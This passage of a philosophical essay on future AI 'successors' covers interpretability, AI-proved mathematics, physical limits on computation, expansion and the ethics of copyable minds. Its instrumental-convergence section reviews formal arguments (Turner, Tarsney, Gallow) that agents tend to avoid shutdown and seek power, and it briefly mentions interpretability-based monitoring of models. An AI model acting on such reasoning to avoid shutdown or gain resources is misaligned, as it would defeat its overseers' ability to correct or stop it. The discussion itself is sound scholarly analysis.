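The researchers then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four leading grandmasters. Each player solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The grandmasters learned from examples, as people learn most things in chess, and didn't need definitions of the concepts.

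All four players found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new puzzles than in the original ones. The study had only four players, few puzzles and no comparison group, so it is weak evidence of how large the benefit was, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. But it is evidence that a machine can develop ideas that the best human experts lack but can learn.

The study can't show that people could learn everything AlphaZero has learned. The researchers had already thrown out any concept they couldn't teach to a weaker machine, so the grandmasters never saw the ones they were most likely to fail to learn. We don't know how many of the rejected candidates were real concepts rather than noise.

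### Distinctions that may have no human counterpart

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that large language models may contain ideas that a teaching study would miss. It calls a distinction a xeno-representation if a model draws and uses it but people have no adequate concept for it. Such a distinction would be stranger than an unusual goal or a surprising scientific idea, because people can understand those once someone explains them.

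Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity that appears when a model reads certain contracts, lullabies and proofs. Strengthening the pattern changes the model's answers in a consistent way. Ten researchers each suggest a description of what the examples have in common, but every description fails on the next batch. The researchers can measure and change the pattern, but they can't say what it means.

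That example is invented, and Pierucci and colleagues do not claim to have found a real one. Instead they give a mathematical argument that there are more possible distinctions than descriptions:

1. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so in principle we could put all possible descriptions in a numbered list.
2. Any set of a model's internal states defines a property, which is the property of being in one of those states.
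3. If the model has infinitely many possible states, a theorem by the mathematician Georg Cantor shows that no numbered list can include all these sets.
4. Some properties therefore have no description.

The mathematics is correct, but it shows very little about real models. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has a finite number of states. A network of ten neurons that can each only be on or off has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible properties, a number with 309 digits. We could describe any of these properties by listing the states that have it, though for a large network the list would be impractically long. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and say that for finite networks the problem becomes one of length and complexity.

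The argument also counts properties that no model uses. If we treat temperature as continuous, the same reasoning shows that a thermometer has properties nobody could ever describe, but this doesn't mean it has alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most possible properties are arbitrary, and say that only experiments can show whether trained models contain xeno-representations.

The argument can't apply to any distinction that a trained model computes. The model's program and stored numbers are a finite string of symbols that specifies exactly how the model draws the distinction. Nobody could learn much by reading billions of numbers, so this description is useless to us, but it exists. A xeno-representation would therefore involve at most psychological closure, not representational closure.

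Their better argument is that researchers' usual search method finds human concepts because it starts with them. To find out how a model represents truth, for example, researchers usually collect sentences they have already labelled true or false, then look for a difference in the model's activity. Repeatedly finding familiar concepts is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. But as Pierucci and colleagues note, models learn mostly from human writing, so much of what they represent is probably familiar.

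They propose looking for patterns that researchers can find repeatedly, that affect the model's behaviour when researchers alter them, and that nobody can describe in a stable way. These are sensible criteria for finding candidates, but someone with the right knowledge might still be able to describe a pattern that met all of them. Park describes a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap round, like the hours on a clock. Researchers worked out that it was turning addition into rotation around a circle, using a branch of mathematics called Fourier analysis. They could see this only because they already knew Fourier analysis. Someone who didn't know it could have taken the same network for a good example of an alien mind.

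### How much interpretability research can explain

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside AI models, have had success with single features. Pierucci and colleagues describe a direction in one model's activity connected with refusing requests. Removing it made the model refuse much less often, and adding it made the model refuse more.

Other methods give less certain results. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activity into many separate features, which people can then inspect and label. But a feature can match its label well and still have little effect on what the model does.

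In December 2026 Jack Lindsey said that Anthropic's interpretability team had found it very hard to explain a model's workings completely, so it had shifted its priorities to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text was going better, and Anthropic already used these translations to monitor its models. But the team did not consider them reliable enough to be the main protection against a dangerous model.

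This is good evidence that today's models are too complicated for people to understand completely with today's methods. It doesn't show that the models contain alien concepts, because a machine with billions of parts would be hard to explain even if every part did something familiar. People can't yet explain a human brain in this way either, though they share its concepts.

Translating a model's activity into text might eventually help to separate the two possibilities. Pierucci and colleagues describe a method in which one system writes a description of the activity and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction were almost perfect and people could understand the descriptions, the model could have at most a few xeno-representations. A poor reconstruction would be harder to interpret, because the missing part could be an alien concept, random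 noise or ordinary detail that the description left out.

### Whether proof without understanding is progress

Mathematicians disagree about how much a proof is worth if nobody understands it. In September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but argued that companies harmed mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. In their view, solving a problem matters mainly as a sign of understanding, and a company that aims only for the solution can fail to produce that understanding.

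The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the mathematician Eugenia Cheng, who compares the Riemann proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a feat of engineering but not of mountaineering. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

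Cheng's comparison leaves out that mathematicians can use a theorem as soon as they know it is true, whereas landing a helicopter on Everest doesn't help anyone else get higher. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that hundreds of papers and books explore what would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The computer check alone established many of their conditional results. Conrad's complaint, which is partly about who has to explain the proof, is fair. But if Alpöge had kept the proof to himself until he had mastered it, Rubinstein, Holtz and the Zagreb team couldn't have started on it in November.

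The check did not give mathematicians what they had most wanted from a proof. Tao had said in March that people valued the problem partly because they expected a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. In WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明*, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London similarly says that knowing a proof exists is different from understanding it, and that understanding is what might lead to new fields and conjectures.

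Gamburd objects even to accepting such proofs. He distinguishes a demonstration, which shows a reader why something is true, from a certificate, which only guarantees that it is. Mathematicians have always relied on results they hadn't checked, but they could ask someone to take them through the argument. Gamburd compares this to holding a promissory note they could cash. If nobody can ever explain the proof, he thinks they are taking the theorem on faith.

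"Faith" seems too strong a word for accepting a result that several independent programs have checked and that anyone with a large enough computer can check again. But Gamburd is right that something would be missing, because a mathematician with an unreadable certificate has a strict proof without understanding why the result is true. Yu and Jia mention a common reply, that people used calculus successfully for more than a century before anyone made it rigorous. Those early users had the opposite problem, since they had no strict proof but had a good intuitive grasp of why their methods worked.

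Understanding a proof also depends on having people who can explain it. Park argues that a proof is a product, whereas understanding is a capacity that people keep only by training one another. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, worries that institutions will train fewer scientists, much as the insurance company stopped hiring junior assessors. A proof that a few specialists can explain today might then become unreadable in practice.

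People already depend on AI for the explanations too. Holtz wrote her note with help from ChatGPT, and Rubinstein used three AI systems for his. Two longer written versions of the Riemann proof, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also relied heavily on AI, and Root.cz reports that no independent human had fully reviewed them. In mathematics, a reader who doubts a step can compare it with the computer-checked proof. Readers would have no such proof to check an AI system's explanation of why it recommended an economic policy, even if the explanation were clear.

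## What can be predicted about successors from physics, goals and selection

People can know some things about a mind without following its thoughts. A successor must obey the laws of physics, however it thinks. If it has goals, some means may help it achieve them, almost whatever they are. The kinds of mind that are common in the distant future will be those that lasted and spread.

### The energy cost of thinking

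When a computer resets a memory cell to 0, whatever the cell held before, it turns two possible states into one. The second law of thermodynamics requires an increase in disorder somewhere else to make up for this, so the computer has to give off heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the minimum heat for erasing one bit as

*k* × *T* × ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and a machine with the same power supply could erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

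Landauer's limit doesn't stop a successor the size of a brain from being far more capable than a person. If all 86 billion neurons in a human brain fired a hundred times a second, they would produce fewer than 10¹³ pulses each second, so at the brain's power the limit would allow about 800 million bit erasures per pulse. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec estimates that a mind equivalent to a human brain would fit into less than 10¹⁵ bits. Erasing them all could take as little as three millionths of a joule, which a brain uses in less than a millionth of a second.

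A computer can also avoid giving off heat by not erasing anything, which engineers call reversible computing. If it adds 3 and 4 and keeps only the 7, it loses information, because 7 could also have come from 2 and 5. If it keeps the 3 as well, it can work backwards to the 4, so no information is lost.

In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg (1999) explains why no mind could rely completely on reversible computing. Correcting an error erases information, because it turns several possible wrong states into one right state. A mind also can't always reverse the process of taking in information from the world. Sandberg expects the energy needed for both to be fairly modest, but any mind that perceives things and corrects its mistakes will give off some heat. Erasing a bit takes about a hundred times less energy at 3 kelvins, the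 temperature of deep space, than at room temperature, so a successor short of energy would have a reason to stay cold.

### Minds the size of planets

Light takes about 0.48 seconds to cross a mind the size of Jupiter. If each part of the mind took a nanosecond per step, it would complete about 480 million steps while a message crossed. Neurons take about a millisecond per step, so a brain would need five and a half days for the same number, which means the two sides of the larger mind would be about as closely in touch as two people who write each other letters.

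Sandberg compares systems by how many steps their parts complete while a signal crosses the whole. The last three systems are his own designs.

| System | Steps per crossing |
|---|---|
| Microprocessor of 1999 | 0.001–0.01 |
| Human brain | about 1 |
| Zeus, a diamond ball somewhat larger than the Earth | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Uranos, a swarm of machines around a star | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Chronos, a ball of quark matter on the scale of a city | 3 × 10²⁰ |

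Chronos is much smaller than Zeus, but its parts are so fast that they would be even more out of touch.

Physical limits shape the design of Zeus, which is 18,000 kilometres across and has 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. All its processors fit into a surface layer about 1,350 metres deep, and the connections between them fill almost everything underneath. At 4 kelvins, Zeus can radiate only 10 billion watts, roughly the output of ten large power stations, which limits it to 2.6 × 10³² bit erasures a second. Its processors could perform up to 10⁴⁹ operations a second. At that rate, it could erase only one bit for every 40 million billion operations, so nearly all its computation would have to be reversible.

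Sandberg's blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* adds that a machine with nanosecond parts can keep them synchronised only if it is at most centimetres across. A planet-sized machine could manage about 25 steps a second. Heat also limits size. A ball with the power density of today's processors would melt if its radius exceeded 29 centimetres and it cooled only by radiating from its surface. At the power density of a human brain, the limit would be two kilometres. Pumping coolant through the interior would help, but the pipes would take up space. Sandberg concludes that a planet-sized computer would either be reversible or consist mostly of storage.

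A mind this large may resemble a society more than a person. Groups of nearby parts could think quickly among themselves and exchange occasional messages with distant groups. The blog post points out that the outside universe might seem frozen to the members but move at a convenient pace for the mind as a whole.

But slow communication needn't prevent a mind from experiencing itself as one. In people, fast low-level systems handle much of perception and movement, and slower ones step in when necessary. Sandberg notes that people experience themselves as single even after surgeons cut the main connection between the halves of the brain. He suggests that a giant mind with many more levels could also be unified at the top. If so, its highest level would register events long after its parts had dealt with them. We can calculate from physics how long the messages would take, but not whether anyone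 would experience the whole.

We can also learn little from physics about what such minds would be for. Sandberg finds that known physics permits hot and cold, tiny and gigantic, fast and slow designs, and says that their exact uses "cannot be predicted".

### Means that suit almost any goal

People can often predict the result of a more capable mind's actions better than the actions themselves, but only if they know its goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and Bostrom argued that some predictions are possible even without knowing the goal, because a few things help with almost any goal and most intelligent agents will therefore want them. Their lists include staying alive, keeping one's present goals, becoming more capable and acquiring resources. For example, an agent that wants to calculate the digits of π can't do so if it is switched off, and it could calculate more of them with more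 computers. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a formal version. For example, suppose a machine can either be switched off or stay on and settle in one of three rooms. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four outcomes, one to each, in 24 ways. Being switched off is best only in the 6 assignments that give it the 4. In the other 18, the machine does better by staying on.

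Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, at least half of the ways of assigning rewards favour avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised this to at least three-quarters for one small environment. In Pac-Man, according to the paper, perhaps only one in a million ways of assigning rewards would make dying immediately the best choice.

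Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how much the claim that most machines would avoid being switched off depends on the way we count outcomes. In one example, the off switch is replaced with a door to Dreamland, a set of states that the machine can move between but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If there are nine dreams and three rooms outside Dreamland, a machine with randomly assigned preferences will have its favorite state in Dreamland three times out of four, so most machines should go in. If they would, we have an easy way to make them safe. But if they would notice that the dreams are all much alike and treat Dreamland as another off switch, then counting states is a poor guide to what they would do.

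Thorstad also objects that agents often don't pursue things that would be useful to them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A machine that found power useful might likewise care about something else more.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a version of the argument that compares the sets of futures an agent could bring about instead of counting states. An agent that stays alive can usually bring about roughly the same future as its death by doing nothing, and it can bring about other futures too. Tarsney proves that if one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to take it. Information and all-purpose resources such as money can widen an agent's options in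 the same way. The Dreamland example doesn't defeat this argument, because counting sheep is also an option for a machine that stays free.

Real options rarely contain one another so neatly. In a small version of Tarsney's example, there are three possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two powers:

- It can rule out one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely.
- It can raise the chance of one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each.

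Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule one out, leaving the other two equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster should rule out the disaster, because it is then certain to be happy, whereas boosting another outcome would give it only a 4/5 chance. An agent that wants a single outcome should boost that outcome, because ruling out another would give it only a 1/2 chance. We can't tell which power an agent will prefer without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power could predict the choices of agents whose goals we know nothing about.

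He concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since such power would help with almost anything. It predicts much less about agents with many strong rivals, because seeking power would be risky and mean giving up other things.

Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. He proves that in any single choice between two acts, randomly chosen desires are equally likely to favour either, even if one of them keeps her alive. He and Tarsney differ partly because Gallow allows Sia to care about how an outcome comes about. To her, a world in which she lived and did nothing might be much better or worse than one in which she died, even if everything else was the same.

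Gallow does find three biases when there are more options or a series of choices. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, or allow her more choices later. But the bias toward more choices can lead her to risk death. Suppose she can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with roulette, so with random desires she will probably play. Gallow judges Bostrom's thesis "mostly false".

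Even the prediction that agents will preserve their goals is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. They seem right about what rationality strictly requires. But an agent that cares about what happens next century can see today that changing its goal would make the result it now wants less likely, and that will often be enough reason not to change it.

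Gallow's results are about minds with random desires, and nobody is likely to build successors that way. An emulation would start with a human fear of death, and developers train AI systems to finish what they are asked to do. Even if successors began with random desires, they wouldn't remain a random sample. If half of a thousand such minds switched themselves off on the first day, the 500 left would all be minds that had chosen to continue. Choosing to survive may therefore be common among successors, even if Gallow is right that reason alone doesn't favour it.

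### Whether successors will spread through space

Even a small advantage in growth eventually lets one kind of mind outnumber another, which is the main reason to expect successors to expand. Suppose a thousand communities live around the Sun and only one of them wants to settle other stars. If its colonies double every thousand years, there will be 1,024 of them after ten thousand years, more than all the communities that stayed. The doubling can't continue forever, because colonies in the middle run out of unsettled stars nearby, but by then most communities will be descended from the one that left.

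Hanson has argued that our descendants have a decent chance of settling other stars and galaxies, perhaps reaching an explosive stage of growth within a million years. Sandberg similarly expects any competition for resources within a civilisation to push it to expand until it reaches the limits of physics and technology.

In *Against the Empire*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2008) thinks these forecasts attribute our biological motives to the successors. Natural selection favoured animals that filled every available habitat and left many offspring. He argues that if biology explains why people colonised the Earth, the urge to expand should fade in minds that have no genes to pass on. He contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps expanding, with a "city-state", which stays compact and improves what it has.

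Ćirković thinks successors would have little economic need to leave home. Nuclear fusion turns less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy, and the gravity of a dead star could supply at least ten times as much. A careful civilisation could live on its local supply for an extremely long time. It would also think less efficiently if it spread out, because of the same delays that would divide a Jupiter-sized mind. It could still watch the rest of the galaxy with telescopes and small probes.

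This is a good argument that a typical successor might not want to expand. But expansion can be selected for even if typical successors don't want it and none has a biological motive, just as bacteria spread without wanting anything. If even a few minds leave, for any reason, and their copies tend to leave too, they will eventually occupy most of the settled space. To prevent this, every city-state would have to stop its own members from leaving, possibly for millions of years.

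A single strong authority would have a reason to keep everyone at home, and could succeed at least for a while. Any colony would soon be beyond its founder's control and might become a rival. An order to a colony ten light years away takes ten years to arrive, which is 3 × 10¹⁷ steps for a mind whose parts take a nanosecond per step. Ćirković also suggests that Dick's Intelligence Principle might replace biological motives, but this could weaken his argument, because minds that wanted more intelligence might seek more matter and energy to build it with.

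The argument for expansion seems stronger over very long periods, if travel between stars is practical. Astronomers haven't found any civilisation that spans many stars. That would be surprising if technological civilisations were common and usually expanded, but there may be no others nearby.

### A world of many kinds of mind

Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, think forecasters pay too much attention to what a single superintelligence would be like. They imagine a network of people, machines, cyborgs, organisations and perhaps even augmented apes and dolphins, each with its own view of the world. Members can exchange parts of their views, and temporary coalitions perform most of the functions of government. In their account, interactions among the members shape society much more than any one member's traits do.

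Signal delays give some support to this picture. Even a civilisation that wanted to think as one mind would have to let its distant parts make most of their own decisions, and over time those parts could diverge.

Abundance is the weaker part of the picture. Veitas and Weinbaum expect technology to remove the need to compete for resources, so that survival becomes "a taken-for-granted baseline" and minds develop in whatever direction interests them. But minds that can copy themselves can use up any finite supply. Moravec puts the number of atoms in the solar system at about 10⁵⁶. If every atom could store a bit and each mind needed 10¹⁵ bits, there would be room for 10⁴¹ minds. A population that started at ten billion and grew by 1% a year would reach that number in about 7,200 years. Settling other stars would only postpone the problem, because nothing can spread faster than light. Abundance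 can last only if minds limit their numbers, which might be difficult to enforce without a central authority.

### Minds that no human concept fits

All these forecasts describe successors as agents, and some rely on assumptions about what agents want. Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, questions whether we are entitled to treat them as agents. He uses the term "bounded posthumanism" for the view that posthumans must share some basic feature of human thought. The philosopher Daryl Wennemann, for example, holds that a true agent must be a person who can give and respond to reasons, so even a very strange posthuman would be social and probably use language. Roden defends "unbounded posthumanism", the view that no theory of agency applies to every possible agent.

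One of his reasons is that people don't understand even their own experience very well. Time seems to flow continuously, but nobody can check this by paying closer attention, just as nobody can remember very fine differences in colour. If we can't work out the structure of our own experience just by having it, we can hardly use it to show what every mind must be like.

He also imagines a "hyperplastic" agent, one that can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure without losing the ability to make more. Suppose, as many philosophers believe, that beliefs and desires depend on physical states but can't be inferred from them. The agent could then never work out what it would believe or want after a change, and any change might delete a desire. The ideas of belief and desire wouldn't help it plan changes to itself, and they might not help us understand it.

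Roden concedes that much hyperplasticity may be impossible "in worlds like ours". His example also depends on an assumption about minds that many philosophers reject. Still, he is right that nobody has shown posthumans must think as people do.

This challenge doesn't affect the predictions from physics, which don't depend on assumptions about minds and could fail only if we are wrong about physics. A hyperplastic agent would still have to use energy to erase every bit, including any part of its old structure that it discarded, and its distant parts still couldn't exchange signals faster than light.

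Selection also works on things without beliefs or desires, so even if our successors have neither, we can still predict that kinds that copy themselves reliably will tend to outnumber kinds that don't. This prediction requires the copies to resemble the originals. An agent that constantly rewrote itself might pass on too little for selection to favour, and then we could predict almost nothing about its descendants.

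Predictions from goals are the least secure, because the theorems apply only to agents with fairly stable preferences. These predictions are most likely to hold for the earliest successors, such as emulations and AI systems trained on human writing, whose behaviour people can already describe in terms of goals. They would become less reliable as successors learned to redesign themselves.

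## Where present moral concepts fail to fit successors

Someone could predict everything successors will do and still be unable to say whether it was good. Vinge expected this because our ideas of good and evil assume "isolated, immutable minds" with only narrow channels between them. People fit that description fairly well, since they communicate slowly and cannot move a memory from one head to another. It would not fit minds that copied and merged pieces of themselves, or that expanded or shrank their self-awareness to suit the problem at hand, as Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to do.

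A moral outlook has several parts, which needn't all fail together. In *Axiological Futurism*, the philosopher John Danaher lists four: which things are good or bad, who counts, how the goods and the beings who count rank against one another, and how to respond to the goods, such as by protecting them or producing as much of them as possible. Copying and merging minds mostly make it hard to say who counts and how many of them there are, but pain could still be bad even if nobody could say whose it was.

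### A thousand copies for an hour

An emulated engineer has to solve a problem by noon. At eleven she pauses herself, makes 1,000 copies and has each try a different approach. At noon a program merges the copies into one mind, which carries on with her life.

| | If each copy is a separate person | If the copies are all one person |
|---|---|---|
| People who lived through the hour | 1,000 | 1 |
| Votes, if there was an election that morning | 1,000 | 1 |
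| Deaths at noon | up to 1,000 | 0 |
| Hours of experience | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The British philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a simpler case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Surgeons divide a man's brain and transplant each half into a new body. Two people wake up, both with his memories and character. If only one half had survived, we would say he had lived through the operation, and it would be odd if the survival of the other half meant he had died. But he can't be both people, because they are different from each other, and neither has a better claim to be him.

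Parfit concluded that personal identity matters less than it seems to. In his view, what matters is that someone will have a person's memories, intentions and character, with the right sort of causal link to that person. Two people can have this connection to the same person at once, and it can be stronger or weaker.

On this view, the engineer's copies lose little when they are merged at noon. If the merger keeps everything, the resulting mind will remember 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. If it keeps only the hour of the copy that solved the problem, the other 999 copies lose an hour each. Each is then like a patient who chats to a nurse while sedated before surgery and later remembers none of it, and nobody thinks that the person who chatted has died. But if the copies had run for fifty years, each would have its own friends and plans, and deleting 999 of them would look like killing. The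 loss grows gradually between those two cases, so there is no exact point at which a merger becomes a death.

Parfit helps the engineer decide whether to be afraid, but he doesn't help election officials decide how to count the copies' votes. If every copy has a vote, anyone who can rent enough computers for a morning can win. If a thousand copies share one vote, a copy that never merges will still have only a thousandth of a vote fifty years later. Children are also new people whom somebody else chose to create, and societies don't let them vote until they are 18. But a copy running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 18 years in under a week. If the law counted calendar years instead, the copy would wait for what felt like 18,000 years.

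Blame is just as hard to assign. Suppose one copy steals a rival's design during the hour. After noon the engineer remembers the theft, along with 999 hours of honest work. *Merging Minds*, a paper on brain-to-brain links and swarms, argues that the leading accounts of collective agency and responsibility are insufficient for such technologies. A court could reasonably make the engineer return the design, but it's much less clear whether she deserves a thief's full punishment or a thousandth of it.

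We use the idea of a person to decide whom to care about, who votes, who owes a debt and who has died. For human beings, one living body answers all of these questions. When a mind can be copied, one body no longer answers them all, so Vinge is right that the ordinary concept fails. It fails mostly at counting, though, because the last row of the table is the same on either view.

Vinge suggested that there might be rules for telling self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. For a human precedent, Danaher and Petersen's *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* cites the philosopher Paul Churchland, who describes the bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain as a wide channel between two otherwise independent systems. By this rule, two minds would be one person if the link between them were as wide as that bundle, but not if they only talked. But the engineer's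 copies exchange nothing before noon, so the rule would make them 1,000 separate people for an hour, and whoever rented the most computers would again win the election.

### What could be good for a mind with no single self

Some successors might have no single self to begin with. Roden draws on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who argues that our sense of being someone depends on having our senses and muscles in one body. A swarm mind made of many mobile parts might have experiences that don't seem to belong to anyone.

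Danaher and Petersen distinguish two ways such a mind could be unified. It has rational unity if its beliefs, desires and plans fit together as one agent's do, and phenomenological unity if its parts share experiences. Both come in degrees. A well-run company has a good deal of rational unity and presumably no phenomenological unity. This distinction helps in applying the three main theories of what makes a life go well.

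Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for anyone and only pain is bad. Their theory is the easiest to apply to a swarm, because it needs experiences but not an owner. Take a swarm of 1,000 parts in which 900 feel a mild pleasure worth 1 unit each and 100 feel a severe pain worth −5. The total is

900 × 1 − 100 × 5 = 400,

so a hedonist who cares only about the total will approve. If the swarm is a single subject, the pain may be like a runner's sore feet during a race she enjoys. If each part is a subject, a hundred of them are suffering so that the others can feel slightly better, which many people would call unjust. There may be no fact about how many subjects a swarm contains, in which case we couldn't say which comparison is right.

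Desire theorists hold that your life goes well if you get what you want. Their theory requires some rational unity but no shared experience. If half the swarm wants to go north and half wants to go south, it isn't clear what would be good for the whole, although Danaher and Petersen fairly point out that individual people have conflicting desires too. A mind that can edit itself is a harder case. People learn to want what they have only slowly and never completely, but such a mind could satisfy all its desires in a second by rewriting them so that it wanted whatever was already happening. On the simplest version of the theory, its life could then hardly go better.

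According to objective-list theorists, some things are good for you whether or not you want or enjoy them. Typical lists include knowledge, achievement and friendship. Danaher and Petersen make a related argument about meaning in life. They say that the main secular theories don't require a single, separate person to feel the satisfaction or bring about the valuable result. They add that it matters far more that somebody finds a cure for cancer than who finds it. This is true mainly because of what the cure does for patients, so it doesn't show that finding the cure was good for the swarm that found it.

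The concept of friendship is harder to apply to minds that can merge. Danaher and Petersen think that merging could perfect intimacy by removing the barriers between people, and they doubt that intimacy depends on separateness. But if two friends merge completely into one mind, there is no longer a friendship between them. A looser union, in which each keeps some sense of being a separate person, would avoid this problem.

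### Autonomy without a life of one's own

Liberal societies give great weight to autonomy, which the philosopher John Rawls described as the ability to form, revise and pursue an idea of the good. Roden points out that this requires practical reasoning and emotions to guide it. A being with no sense of self might have neither in the form we know, and might be unable to experience itself as having a life that could go better or worse. Roden's earlier paper, *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (2010), concludes that neither autonomy nor responsibility would apply to such a being.

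Roden's case that a mind without a subject is conceivable relies partly on Kant. Kant thought that human experience requires a subject who combines sensations into a single world, but he allowed that another kind of thinker might know things directly, without sensations to combine. This makes a mind without a subject a coherent idea, but it doesn't show that anybody could build one.

If a successor had no autonomy, we couldn't ask for its consent before switching it off for repairs, at least in the sense in which we ask a patient. However, most people think it is wrong to hurt newborn babies and mice, even though they have no plans for their lives. A successor without autonomy would still have a moral claim if it could suffer, though it would lack the kind of claim that depends on autonomy.

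Autonomy would also matter in judging how the being came about. The Borg in *Star Trek*, discussed by Roden and by Danaher and Petersen, are a collective that absorbs people by force and suppresses their ability to reflect. A viewer who has no idea what it is like to be the collective can still object on behalf of the people it absorbed, who had lives of their own and didn't want to lose them.

### Courage without death

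For Aristotle, the clearest case of courage was a soldier facing death in battle. An emulation that backed itself up every hour could run into a burning building and risk losing only an hour of memories. It could also remove its fear beforehand, and Aristotle thought a man who feared nothing would be mad or insensitive to pain, not brave.

Virtues have changed with circumstances before. Danaher draws on the historian Ian Morris, who argues that the way a society gets its energy shapes its values. Foragers have a precarious food supply and compete with rival bands, so they prize sharing and bravery in combat. Farming societies relied on heavy manual labour and inherited land, and came to justify hierarchy and favour orderly ways of settling disputes. Industrial societies are much less tolerant of violence. Danaher adds that if machines did all the important thinking, people might come to prize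 leisure, play and abundance. Morris and Danaher both describe simplified types that no real society matches exactly.

Courage would probably survive in a narrower form. A mind with perfect backups could still lose things that no backup restores, such as a friend's trust, or its job after it reported a crime. We already call people brave for risking these. Generosity would also still mean something, because scarcity would remain even if minds kept copying themselves. A mind could give away a copy of a song without losing anything, but if it gave up its computing time during a shortage, it would lose part of its life.

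Some virtues might matter more than they do now. If a mind can delete its wish to keep a promise right after making the promise, other minds will want to know whether it does so.

### Asking those who have lived both lives

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that the better of two kinds of pleasure is the one that all or almost all people who know both prefer. He thought it better to be a dissatisfied human being than a satisfied pig, and dismissed the pig's opinion because the pig knows only its own side of the question.

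We should be wary of asking an emulation whether posthuman life is better, even if it seems an ideal judge because it remembers a human childhood and has since greatly expanded its mind. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) explains why in *Becoming a Vampire*. Imagine that all your friends have become vampires. They love it and say they would never go back, but they can't explain it to you because only a vampire can know what it's like. You have one chance to join them. Their enthusiasm shows that vampires like being vampires, but it reflects preferences they have as vampires, and you have to decide using your human preferences.

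The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes two changes in such cases. The person learns what something is like, which they could not have learned any other way, and their core preferences and goals change. Mill's test needs judges who have been through the first change, but the second makes their verdict suspect. For example, a pill that did nothing except make people glad they had taken it would pass the test. Blackford, in *Destiny and Desire*, makes the same point about radical enhancement, which he says will alter the standards by which people later judge whether to enhance.

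Paul concludes that you can't rationally make such a choice by comparing what the two lives would be like for you, because you don't know what one of them is like. You can still choose based on whether you want to discover who you would become. You could also rely on general facts about how people respond to the change, but Paul finds this unsatisfying for such a personal decision. In *Transformative Choices*, Chang denies that choices like those Paul describes, in which a later event transforms you, raise any difficulty for standard theories of rational choice.

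Whoever is right about individuals, a society deciding whether to let millions of people transform themselves would have to rely on general facts, but most of those facts would come from reports by people whose judgment the change had altered.

Emulation might allow a fairer test than any Mill could have run. Engineers could leave one copy of a volunteer unchanged, alter another for a year, then reverse the alteration and let the two copies talk. The restored copy would have human preferences again, so nobody could dismiss its judgment as a product of altered preferences. But a mind returned to human capacity might be unable to hold what it had experienced, and might remember the year only about as well as people remember dreams.

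### Goods we may already value without knowing it

Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, argues that some posthuman goods may already be ours. He uses a theory from the philosopher David Lewis, on which a thing counts as one of your values exactly when you would wish to desire it, provided you were

- perfectly acquainted with it; and
- thinking about it as clearly as possible.

To exclude cravings, Lewis asks what you would wish to desire rather than what you desire. A smoker wants a cigarette but may wish she didn't.

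Bostrom thinks there may be posthuman ways of living that we would want, given our present dispositions, if we knew what they were like. We can't want them now because we lack the senses or intelligence to know. Similarly, a six-year-old who is bored by string quartets may already have the dispositions that will lead them to love the music later. If Bostrom is right, exploring posthuman life could be a way of realising our present ideals.

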